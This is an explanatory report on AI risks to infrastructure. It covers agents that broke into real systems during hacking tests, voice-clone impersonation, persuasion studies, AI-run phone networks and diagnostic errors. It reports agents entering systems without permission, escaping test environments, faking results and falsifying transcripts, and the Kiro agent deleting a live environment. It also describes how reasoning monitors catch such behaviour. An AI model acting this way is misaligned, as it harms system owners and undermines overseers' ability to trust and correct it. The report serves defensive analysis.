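None of these reports, which run to the end of November 2026, describes mass harm or an agent that altered a diagnosis, disabled a public network or entered a nuclear command system. The closest any agent came to medicine was the Medicare portal, which held statistics, not the records doctors use for treatment. On 4 July, heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents knocked out the company's internal software service, which was the closest any incident came to a network failure.

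There are other reasons to be cautious about generalising from this record. Most of the agents had instructions to hack something, and many ran without the protections that customers get. OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is the company's own measurement of one kind of misbehaviour, but it suggests that laboratory tests of a model without these additions are a poor guide to how the finished product behaves.

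Still, the agents entered real systems without permission, in some cases after writing that they should not. The Medicare agent did so without being told to hack. The problem extends beyond one developer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions possible investigations into tens of thousands of breaches, but it names no source, so the figure deserves little weight for now.

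The lack of reports about hospitals or phone networks is only partly reassuring, because incidents can go unnoticed for a long time. The table gives the approximate delays in the cases with known dates.

| Case | Setting | Time until somebody noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Hacking tests | Up to three months |
| Medicare portal | Internal research task | Up to eight weeks |
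| Hugging Face | Hacking test | Up to five days |
| WorkOS | Hacking test | Five days |
| AISI's exercise | Hacking test | Up to three days |

A changed line in a patient's record could easily stay hidden for longer than any of these intrusions. Reporting is also still voluntary in Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has promised to make it compulsory, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review recommended only that officials consider it. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

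The cases suggest that misaligned action is more likely when a task is, or appears to be, beyond the agent's ability. During the Hugging Face attack, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. AISI found that some of its misbehaving agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible, although others misbehaved with instructions that worked. In these cases, agents pursued the request by means that nobody wanted, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

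An agent that renews prescriptions could end up in the same position without any hacking. Suppose a clinic tells it to clear every request by the evening, but some patients lack a required blood test. If the agent can edit the records, it could finish the job by marking those tests as done. The clinic can make this much less likely by letting the agent leave requests unfinished, and can prevent it by not letting the agent edit test records.

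Denying an agent access to a system prevents harm only if the agent can't get around the restriction. The Medicare agent had no account or password for the files it read, and the ExploitGym agents officially had no internet connection. An assessor who listed only what these agents were allowed to do would have underestimated the worst harm they could cause. For a capable agent, the list should also include whatever it could reach through a weak password or an unrepaired flaw. On this evidence, misaligned action is a practical danger wherever such an agent has a hard task and a way around its limits, but nobody yet knows how often it would happen in a hospital, a phone network or a nuclear command centre.

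### What the developers changed

OpenAI isolated the model behind most of the attack and paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also began to separate its test environments more strictly, so that one breach alone does not give access to the internet or other internal networks. Its training now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely.

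OpenAI's main new safeguard is software that monitors the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. After a severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise should pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this assessment knowing what to look for, and the next incident may look different.

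Monitoring also depends on people passing on what they see. One OpenAI team had noticed the message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with the July outage did not understand what this meant. The records also need protecting. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only in small tests. A hospital or network operator would therefore want to store its logs where the agent cannot write to them.

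Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and has promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing firms. The incident database of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also records a temporary halt in training (*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, 2026). AISI now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

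There is some evidence that OpenAI now reacts faster. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that an alarm now goes off when a model under test uses the internet in a forbidden way. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*, he said the changes had allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI had sent its email about the Medicare intrusion about four weeks after recording it internally. Quick notice can help the victim limit the damage, but it comes after the agent has already gained access.

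## Preventing forged and altered messages

In AISI's exercise, an agent used invented people to pressure the software maintainer, who refused. A request that seems to come from one's boss is harder to refuse, and AI can now imitate the boss. AI can also change the meaning of a genuine message while summarising or translating it, or persuade many people in separate conversations.

### Imitating a trusted person

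A forger first collects samples of a person's speech or writing. A short recording is enough to copy a voice, and most senior officials have hours of speech online. An LLM can copy a writing style from some old emails or posts. The forger then picks a channel on which the recipient might expect to hear from this person, and sets up an account or number that looks right. Finally, the forger makes the request, often with a reason to hurry. Because the voice is familiar, the recipient assumes they know who is calling and thinks only about what the caller wants.

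In mid-June 2025, somebody used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal with a display name that looked like an official email address. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two got voicemails, and one got a text inviting them to talk on Signal. The State Department thought the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that the department warned all US embassies and consulates.

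Neither outlet reports that anyone was fooled, so the case is evidence of how easily an impostor can reach senior officials, but not of how often they believe the voice. Signal's encryption didn't help because it stops outsiders from reading messages but doesn't prove who owns an account. Forged video has worked at least once, in 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI imitations of colleagues. A forged message to the leader of a nuclear state would follow the same steps, with much more at stake.

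### Changing the meaning of a genuine message

An LLM summarises a text by composing new sentences, not by copying existing ones. It generates them word by word, based on what is likely to follow from the original and the instruction to shorten it. The summary usually keeps the meaning, but it can omit a condition or attribute a statement to the wrong person. Suppose a water company finds a chemical in its supply and writes "Do not drink tap water, even after boiling it." If a phone shortens this to "Boil tap water before drinking", people who follow the summary will drink the chemical. Checking the sender's identity would not reveal the error, because the company did send the original warning.

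Translation carries the same risk, and the sender may be unable to read the result. A person who approves a message drafted by an assistant can compare it with what they meant, but automation bias makes them less likely to do so carefully.

Apple's notification summaries are a precedent for altered messages. In December 2024 they showed some iPhone users a false report, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps.

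The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then measured how common such errors are. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. Journalists rated over 3,000 answers in June and July 2025 and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and included cases where the assistant credited a false claim to a broadcaster that had not made it. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the other assistants in under 25%.

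The assistants seem to have improved. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that an earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51% of answers, compared with 37% in the new study. The 37% presumably covers only the questions comparable with the BBC's earlier ones, since the new study's overall figure was 45%.

The 45% figure is not a good estimate of how often an assistant garbles a warning. Many of the faults concerned sources, and answering an open question about the news is harder than shortening a text the user supplies. The models have also changed since mid-2025. To find its own rate, a hospital or utility would have to test the assistant on its own messages and count the changes that could hurt somebody.

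The simplest protection is to show the original message next to its summary. For public warnings, officials can prepare fixed wordings in each language before an emergency, so that nobody needs a new translation during one. They can have a fluent speaker check the wordings at that stage, since an LLM can't independently check its own translation.

### Persuading people one at a time

An AI system can persuade people without using a false identity or altering a text. It can ask them what they think, answer their objections and continue the conversation. It can do this with thousands of people at once, and because each person sees different text, it is hard for outsiders to check what the AI has told them.

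Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had three weeks to prepare. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

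| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters did not improve significantly after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said. But the AI's lead over them disappeared when it had to write messages as short and as slow as theirs. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A messaging service could therefore weaken a persuasive AI by limiting the length and speed of its messages, if the service knew which accounts to limit.

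When the researchers went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, talking to the AI raised charity donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

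A message's effect on people's opinions may not match its effect on their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI to ask people to sign real petitions, which raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed. A hostile campaign might therefore achieve more by urging existing supporters to act than by trying to win new ones.

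In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in Science in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues consider what many such agents could do together. Each invented persona would have its own memory and style, and the group would learn from people's reactions. The personas could make a fringe view look popular, which matters because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. The paper argues from existing research and reports no new experiment. In its main historical example, Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held such campaigns back. That is plausible, but *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) cautions that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous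 swarms are in wide use.

### How much of this carries over to ordinary life

The researchers paid participants, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Few people would give a campaign's text message that much attention, so the experiments may greatly overstate what persuasive AI can do in practice.

Figures from American campaigns support this objection. Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, the group Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that just over 10,000 replied (less than 1%). CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the firm Vector Political sent over 3 million texts and had about 35,000 conversations (1.2%). A partner at Vector had earlier said that 5–10% of people reply, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get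 more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Both figures may be right if most replies were too short to count as conversations, or if people got several texts each.

These numbers measure attention, not votes. Northeastern University (2026) reports that ordinary texts without AI raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 US midterm elections, or 2.5 extra voters per thousand people.

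A rough calculation indicates how much the missing attention matters. *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that about one in 25 American participants changed their voting intention after talking to a chatbot in an experiment before the 2024 US election. If the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin were as easy to persuade, 400 would have switched. About a third of the American effect remained after a month, which would leave about 130 people out of 1.1 million. That could decide a very close local election but is far from mass manipulation.

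*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48–74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. It also estimates that ordinary campaigning is much easier to scale up.

The objection is weaker for chatbots that people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week, so nobody has to win their attention first. A chatbot's developer, or an attacker who had changed its instructions, could slightly bias its answers to all its users. Repeated conversations might also sustain an effect that otherwise fades. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

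### What each safeguard stops and misses

**Calling back** means hanging up and dialling the supposed sender on a number from the recipient's own directory, never one from the message. This works however good the imitation is, because the forger normally doesn't control that number. It fails if the forger has taken over the real person's phone, or if an honest sender is passing on something false. Perhaps more often, people skip the call because they don't want to question a superior. An organisation can make calling back easier by requiring it for certain actions, whoever gives the order and however genuine it sounds.

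**Signed caller identity.** Phone companies in the United States and Canada use a standard called STIR/SHAKEN to stop callers from displaying somebody else's number. The caller's company attaches a digital signature with one of three ratings: the customer may use this number, the company knows the customer but not their right to the number, or the company knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's company then verifies the signature. The standard does not verify who is speaking or what they say. A fraudster with a legitimately obtained number can get the best rating, and calls can lose their signature in older parts of the network. STIR/SHAKEN would not have exposed the Rubio impersonator's voicemails, because they were sent through Signal.

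A **provenance record** is signed data that state where a file came from and how it was changed. Under C2PA, the main technical standard, a camera or editing program computes a digital fingerprint of the file, adds the history of edits and signs the result. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. But a forger can delete the record or take a screenshot, and most genuine files have no record, so a missing record proves little. A valid signature also doesn't show that the content is true. Records are most useful where an organisation signs everything it publishes and tells recipients to reject anything unsigned. For online accounts, Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger provenance one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, though they warn that attackers can hijack verified accounts and that compulsory real names would endanger dissidents.

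**Detection tools** look for traces that AI generators leave in sound, images or text. Their accuracy depends heavily on the material. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024, open-source detectors scored roughly half what they had on older test sets. Newer generators have appeared since, so even that result is a poor guide to how well detectors would identify a fake made today.

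When fakes are rare, most of a detector's alarms can also be false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fake calls but wrongly flags 5% of real ones. It will catch nine fakes and flag about 500 real calls. Fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct, and staff will soon ignore them. Detectors are more useful for choosing which recordings an expert should examine, or for finding groups of accounts that act together, although these accounts can learn to imitate a genuine crowd.

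Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text so that software can recognise it. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this. They must also disclose when text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-written, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

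These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a recent amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI but left these duties in force, with one exception for older generators. Under the provisional deal described by the law firm Sidley, generators on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Ropes & Gray, companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that the European Commission completed in June.

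A criminal who clones a voice will ignore the duty to disclose it. The duty to mark AI-generated content applies to the company that makes the generator, so it might expose a careless criminal, but a forger can look for software that leaves no mark. Labels may also do little against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found that labelling AI-generated messages makes them less persuasive.

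Warning people about an AI's purpose seems to work better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that an LLM can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, participants who read this warning changed their political attitudes about 48% less after talking with an LLM. Their general trust in AI did not fall significantly. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and participants read the warning just before the conversation. A hostile campaign is unlikely to show such a warning, but a messaging service could.

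### A forged order to cut off a hospital's oxygen

Suppose a technician is working alone on the night shift at a hospital and gets a call. The phone shows the number of the head of facilities, and a familiar voice says oxygen is leaking near an electrical fire and tells the technician to close the main valve immediately. The voice is forged, and closing the valve would cut off oxygen to patients on ventilators.

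Signed caller identity could stop the attack before the technician picks up, if the forger has faked the number and the hospital's phone system shows the warning. The forger can get round this by using another phone and saying the usual one is broken. A detector might flag the voice during the call. A provenance record would not help, because a live call has no file to check, and the forger won't announce that the voice is artificial.

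The call-back stops the attack at the next step. The technician hangs up and calls the head of facilities using the number on the printed list, and the head of facilities knows nothing about a leak. If nobody answers, the technician can ask a nurse near the supposed leak to look, because the forger can't influence what the nurse sees.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that signed identity stops 30 of 100 such calls and a detector flags 60% of the remaining 70, leaving 28 that seem genuine. Used alone, a call-back that exposes 95% of forgeries would let through five of the 100. With all three safeguards, one or two would get through. But if staff stop calling back whenever the detector raises no alarm, all 28 succeed, and adding the detector has made the hospital less safe than it would have been with call-backs alone.

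If the technician believes the caller, the hospital can still require a second person to approve closing the main valve, after the wards confirm that their patients have oxygen cylinders. This also protects against a genuine order that an AI assistant has garbled, for example by turning "close the valve to ward 3" into "close the valve". Because a real fire may leave no time for these checks, the rule should let staff who can see the fire close the local valve immediately, and keep the checks for the main valve.

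The hospital also needs a second route for these calls in case the phones are down, such as handheld radios.

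## Keeping phone networks and emergency calls working under AI management

Calling back requires a working phone network, and operators increasingly use AI to run their networks. AI steers traffic by measuring how busy each mast is and moving phones to a quieter one. It predicts faults by comparing current readings, such as temperatures and error counts, with those that came before past failures. It also proposes new settings to an engineer or installs them itself. Changing settings carries the most risk because it can cause a fault, whereas AI that only predicts faults can at worst miss one, and because nearly every call and message depends on a fairly small number of routers, the machines that direct data through the network.

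### How much operators leave to AI

TM Forum, an industry association, rates network autonomy from Level 0 to Level 5, according to whether people or systems do each part of the work.

| Level | Carrying out changes | Monitoring | Analysing and deciding | Setting goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2 | Software | Shared | People | People |
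| 3 | Software | Software | Shared | People |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software | Shared |
| 5 | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Telecoms Tech News (2026) points out that a Level 4 rating applies to one job in one part of a network, whereas Level 5 would cover everything. In June 2026, the Australian broadband company NBN Co earned a Level 4 rating for dealing with a weather condition that bends radio signals and weakens wireless broadband. According to its supplier Ericsson, an AI agent predicts the problem, finds the cause, applies a fix and can reverse it, without needing human help during normal operation. People still set the goal and must handle anything outside normal operation.

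By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 Level 4 ratings to 17 operators, but only 21% of respondents to its survey put their operations as a whole at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. The consultancy Bain found that 20% of the operators it surveyed claimed Level 4 or 5 in selected areas. Heavy Reading's *Plotting a Course Toward Autonomous Operations* (2025) cites TM Forum as placing most operators at Levels 1 or 2, while TM Forum's website now places them between Levels 2 and 3. AI therefore runs a growning number of separate jobs, but it probably doesn't run any national network as a whole.

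At Level 4, the software has "act" access for its own job. But software already carries out changes at Level 2, where people still make all the decisions, so a person's mistake can spread through a network at machine speed without any AI.

### How one wrong change spreads

AI did not cause any of the next three outages, but they give an idea of how much damage one faulty change can do.

On 15 January 1990, a switch in AT&T's American long-distance network detected a minor fault and reset itself. When it came back into service, its messages triggered a bug in neighbouring switches, which also reset and triggered the bug in their own neighbours. All 114 switches had the bug because AT&T had installed the same new software on them a few weeks earlier. Roughly half of the calls on the network failed for about nine hours. The network had plenty of spare routes, but they ran through switches with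 the same bug, which made this a common-cause failure.

The Canadian operator Rogers lost its whole network on 8 July 2022. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for the Canadian regulator, Rogers staff deleted a filter at 4:43 in the morning while tidying up some settings. The filter had limited how much routing information reached the core routers at the centre of the network, and these routers had no overload limit of their own. Within 15 minutes, they had received more than their memory could hold and stopped handling traffic. Mobile and fixed services shared the same core, so more than 12 million customers lost both. The outage lasted about 26 hours.

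Rogers took so long to recover partly because its engineers needed the broken network to repair it. They couldn't reach the routers remotely or read the routers' error logs, and many couldn't phone each other, so Rogers had to send rival companies' SIM cards to its sites. Finding the cause took about 14 hours, partly because the engineers had made several other changes that night and didn't know which one to undo.

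The third outage was much smaller but seems to have led to deaths. On 18 September 2025, the Australian operator Optus and its contractor Nokia upgraded a firewall, which controls what traffic may pass. They should have rerouted traffic first. RNZ (2025) reports that Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions and that Nokia then chose and approved the wrong method. Ordinary calls went through by another path, but many calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, failed. Information Age reports that about 75% of more than 600 emergency calls failed over 14 hours. In *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, Chisholm recalled that Optus had initially told the Australian communications department that afternoon that up to ten calls were affected.

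The number of deaths is less certain. Information Age gives an initial count of four, while Chisholm told the Senate there were three. Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) links the outage to two deaths, but iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court* still gives four. These counts don't prove that an ambulance would have saved the people who died. In July 2026, the Australian regulator sued Optus for 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency-call duties, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000.

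### A false warning to a whole state

A working network can also do harm by delivering a false message. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook an exercise for a real attack and sent the public a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, which ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". Phones and television stations across the state carried it. This was also a human error, with no AI involved.

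The agency discovered the mistake almost immediately but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. According to MPR News (2018), the agency told the governor at 8:09, two minutes after the alert, and posted a denial on social media at 8:20. The governor didn't share it until 8:24 because he didn't know his Twitter password. The correction went out through the alert system at 8:45. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, the FCC, the US communications regulator, concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay.

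The FCC said the agency afterwards worked with its vendor on technical safeguards and began requiring two people to approve every alert. The same protections suit an AI system that drafts warnings. One person can approve each draft after checking the original report of the danger, and a second can approve the broadcast. The agency should also have a correction ready that staff can send without the AI. Unlike a change to a router setting, an alert cannot be reversed once people have read it. The FCC's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* testimony (2018) adds that false alerts can make people trust the next real one less.

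### Changes made by AI, and intruders in the network

The best-documented outage involving a change made by an AI tool happened at the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) in mid-December 2025. Engineers let Kiro, AWS's AI coding agent, change a live system. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon says the incident affected only a tool that shows customers their costs, and blames misconfigured access controls, which could cause trouble with any developer tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

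The two explanations are compatible, since Kiro chose a drastic action that the permissions allowed. Amazon denies the Financial Times' claim of a second such outage at AWS. According to Last Week in AWS, Amazon published another rebuttal in March 2026, about incidents on its shopping site.

As of November 2026, no phone operator appears to have publicly blamed an AI tool for an outage. This is mildly reassuring, but most AI in phone networks is still used only for narrow tasks, and an operator may prefer not to say which tool made a bad change.

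Attackers have already gained the kind of access that could cause an outage. In late 2024, American officials said that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies. The group collected customers' call records and intercepted some political figures' communications. China denies involvement. The known purpose was spying, and no public evidence links the group to a deliberate outage. If an AI agent manages a network, an intruder who takes over the agent gains its access. An intruder might also falsify the measurements the agent relies on, causing the agent to make harmful changes while appearing to work normally.

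### The case that AI shortens outages

People took 14 hours to find the fault at Rogers, and Optus took most of a day to learn how many emergency calls had failed. AI that compares thousands of alarms could plausibly do better. Cognizant's *Why AI is creating a new divide in telecom* (2026) says operators report 30–40% fewer unplanned outages after starting to use AI to predict mast failures, and that many have cut repair times from several hours to under 45 minutes. It puts normal network availability at about 99.9%, but says operators with years of AI use, such as Telefónica and SK Telecom, regularly reach 99.97% to 99.99%.

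Cognizant sells technology services to operators and gives no method for these figures. The better operators may have had more reliable networks before they used AI. If the gain were real, though, it would be large. Availability of 99.9% means 8.8 hours without service a year, and 99.97% means 2.6 hours. To cancel out that gain, AI would have to cause an extra outage as long as the 26-hour one at Rogers about every four years (26 ÷ 6.1 ≈ 4.3).

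Hours without service do not fully measure harm. When one mast fails, a neighbour's phone on another network probably still works, and ambulance crews can still talk to the hospital. A national outage removes many of these alternatives at once. So even if the figures are accurate, they support using AI to repair single masts much more than letting it change core routers on its own.

AI might not have helped Rogers much either, since software without access to the error logs would have had as much trouble finding the fault as the engineers did. A prediction is also useless if nobody acts on it. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Telstra, Verizon, AT&T* (2026) reports another failure that did not involve AI, in which the Australian operator Telstra ignored a supplier's warning about a timing server months before the server caused a nationwide mobile outage.

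### Safeguards against a wrong change

Operators often introduce changes in stages, so that trouble appears in a small part of the network first. Rogers originally rated its seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but after the first five phases went well, its risk-scoring software lowered the rating for the sixth to "Low". Staff therefore didn't need to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval. Operators could come to trust an AI agent too much in the same way after it had made a thousand successful changes. The operator should rate each change by what it could break, regardless of the agent's record.

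Making changes in stages also does little when one machine can overwhelm the others. Rogers began by changing a single router, and 15 minutes later all the core routers were overloaded. A realistic laboratory test might have exposed the danger, and an overload limit in the core routers, which Rogers has since added, would have contained it. Such a limit needs testing too, because an Optus outage in November 2023 began when a safety preset in the company's routers was triggered, according to iTnews. A limit that discards excess information is safer than one that disconnects the router.

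Engineers also have to monitor emergency calls separately from total calls. During the 2025 Optus outage, a count of all calls could have looked fairly normal while emergency calls failed. Software that counts completed emergency calls could raise an alarm within minutes, and it needs only read access.

**Automatic reversal** restores the last working settings if a change goes wrong. It works best when the router itself stores the old settings and restores them unless an engineer confirms the change within, say, ten minutes, so that reversal works even if the engineer loses contact with the router. The AI that made the change should not supply the signal that triggers the reversal. Reversal can shorten an outage without preventing it. Even after Rogers had found the cause of its outage, it had to let phones back on gradually, since millions reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network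 again. Reversal also can't restore anything the AI has deleted unless there is a copy.

**Limits on what an agent may alter** can prevent damage. Separate software can refuse any command to delete a filter, change a core router or touch the path of emergency calls unless a person approves it. It can also cap how many machines the agent changes in an hour. Kiro's permissions allowed it to delete a live system, and a limit of this kind would have stopped it. Amazon responded by requiring a colleague to review access to live systems. That may help, but Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) notes that three Nokia engineers reviewed the method for the firewall upgrade, and the upgrade still went ahead.

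**Separate access for repair** means a second network that engineers use only to reach the equipment. Rogers now has one, along with connections from other providers and more SIM cards from rival carriers for key staff. According to the CRTC's *General Information* page on the case, Rogers says it has carried out all of Xona's recommendations. A second network gives intruders another way in, so it needs its own passwords. The AI agent should not hold these passwords, because a fault in the agent could then disable the repair network too.

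Rogers also decided to split its mobile and fixed services between two cores, at a cost of C$261 million. Xona considers this a design choice rather than a necessary repair. The split would keep one service running if the other failed, but an AI agent allowed to change both cores could still bring both down at once.

### Getting an emergency call through anyway

If a phone can't find its own network, it can usually make an emergency call over a rival's, but this safeguard is unreliable in the most common kind of core failure. When Rogers' core failed, its masts kept transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that couldn't carry their calls, though some newer phones did switch. At Optus, too, emergency calls failed to move to rival networks. According to TelSoc, Kerry Schott's independent review described this as "most troubling" and possibly a problem for the whole industry.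 Optus has begun studying how handsets behave, starting with Apple and Samsung phones.

One remedy is to make a mast stop transmitting when it loses its connection to the core network, which forces phones to look for another network. But this might not have helped at Optus, where the masts could still carry ordinary calls. Operators need to test what happens when only emergency calls fail, using the phones people own, and find out whether a rival network can handle the extra calls. A year later, another Optus fault blocked 46 emergency calls, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026).

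Finally, operators can hold drills in which engineers run and repair the network without automation. As AI takes over routine faults, engineers get less practice and see mainly the difficult ones. Xona recommends more than discussion exercises, but there is little public evidence on how quickly network engineers lose their skills or how much drills help. A useful drill would switch off the AI, the normal phones and remote access together, since a real failure may disable all three at once. It should also include telling the emergency services. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that carry Canada's emergency calls, which couldn't warn the call centres until then.

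## Measuring diagnostic errors and how many patients they reach

A wrong diagnosis can stay hidden for much longer than a network outage, because many patients recover anyway and some would have got worse even with the right treatment. Counting a diagnostic AI's errors therefore requires comparing its answers with experts' judgement, or following patients until their actual condition is clear, rather than waiting for complaints.

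### How a diagnostic AI goes wrong without an attacker

Diagnostic software learns from past patients and tends to do worse on patients who differ from them. A program trained on X-rays of adults may misread a child's lungs. A hospital can test for this by running the software on its own patients without acting on the output, then comparing that output with the final diagnoses for each age group and clinic. With an LLM, testers can also change details of a case that should make no difference. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, made ten such changes to each of 100 cases, and every model they tested did worse on the altered versions.

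An AI also has only the information it is given about a patient. Someone who asks about a headache may not mention that it came on suddenly, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Testers can remove a decisive fact like this from a case and see whether the AI asks about it before answering.

LLMs sometimes invent findings, such as a normal result from a blood test that nobody carried out. Wu and colleagues cite research in which models confidently described images they had never received. Evaluators can measure this by withholding an image or a result and counting how often the AI describes it anyway.

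Omissions are harder to spot because an answer can be correct in every sentence and still leave out a test the patient needs. Testers therefore have to write down beforehand what a good answer must contain.

Many tools calculate a risk score and raise an alarm when it passes a set threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives but fewer false negatives. Testers should count both kinds of error at the threshold the hospital uses, as the review *Transforming sepsis management* recommends, because a tool can perform well overall even if its threshold is badly chosen.

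Medical exams test little of this. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, already organized, and often lists the possible answers, so an LLM doesn't have to ask for a missing fact or think of a test nobody has mentioned. LLMs now get nearly perfect marks on licensing exams, which is evidence that they know a lot of medicine but only weak evidence of how well they handle real patients.

### Alarms that are mostly false

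Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic patient records, released software in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published a test of it on about 38,000 hospital stays. The software missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays.

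Other hospitals had mixed results. A common measure of such software, the AUC, is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and got 0.65. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in outside studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

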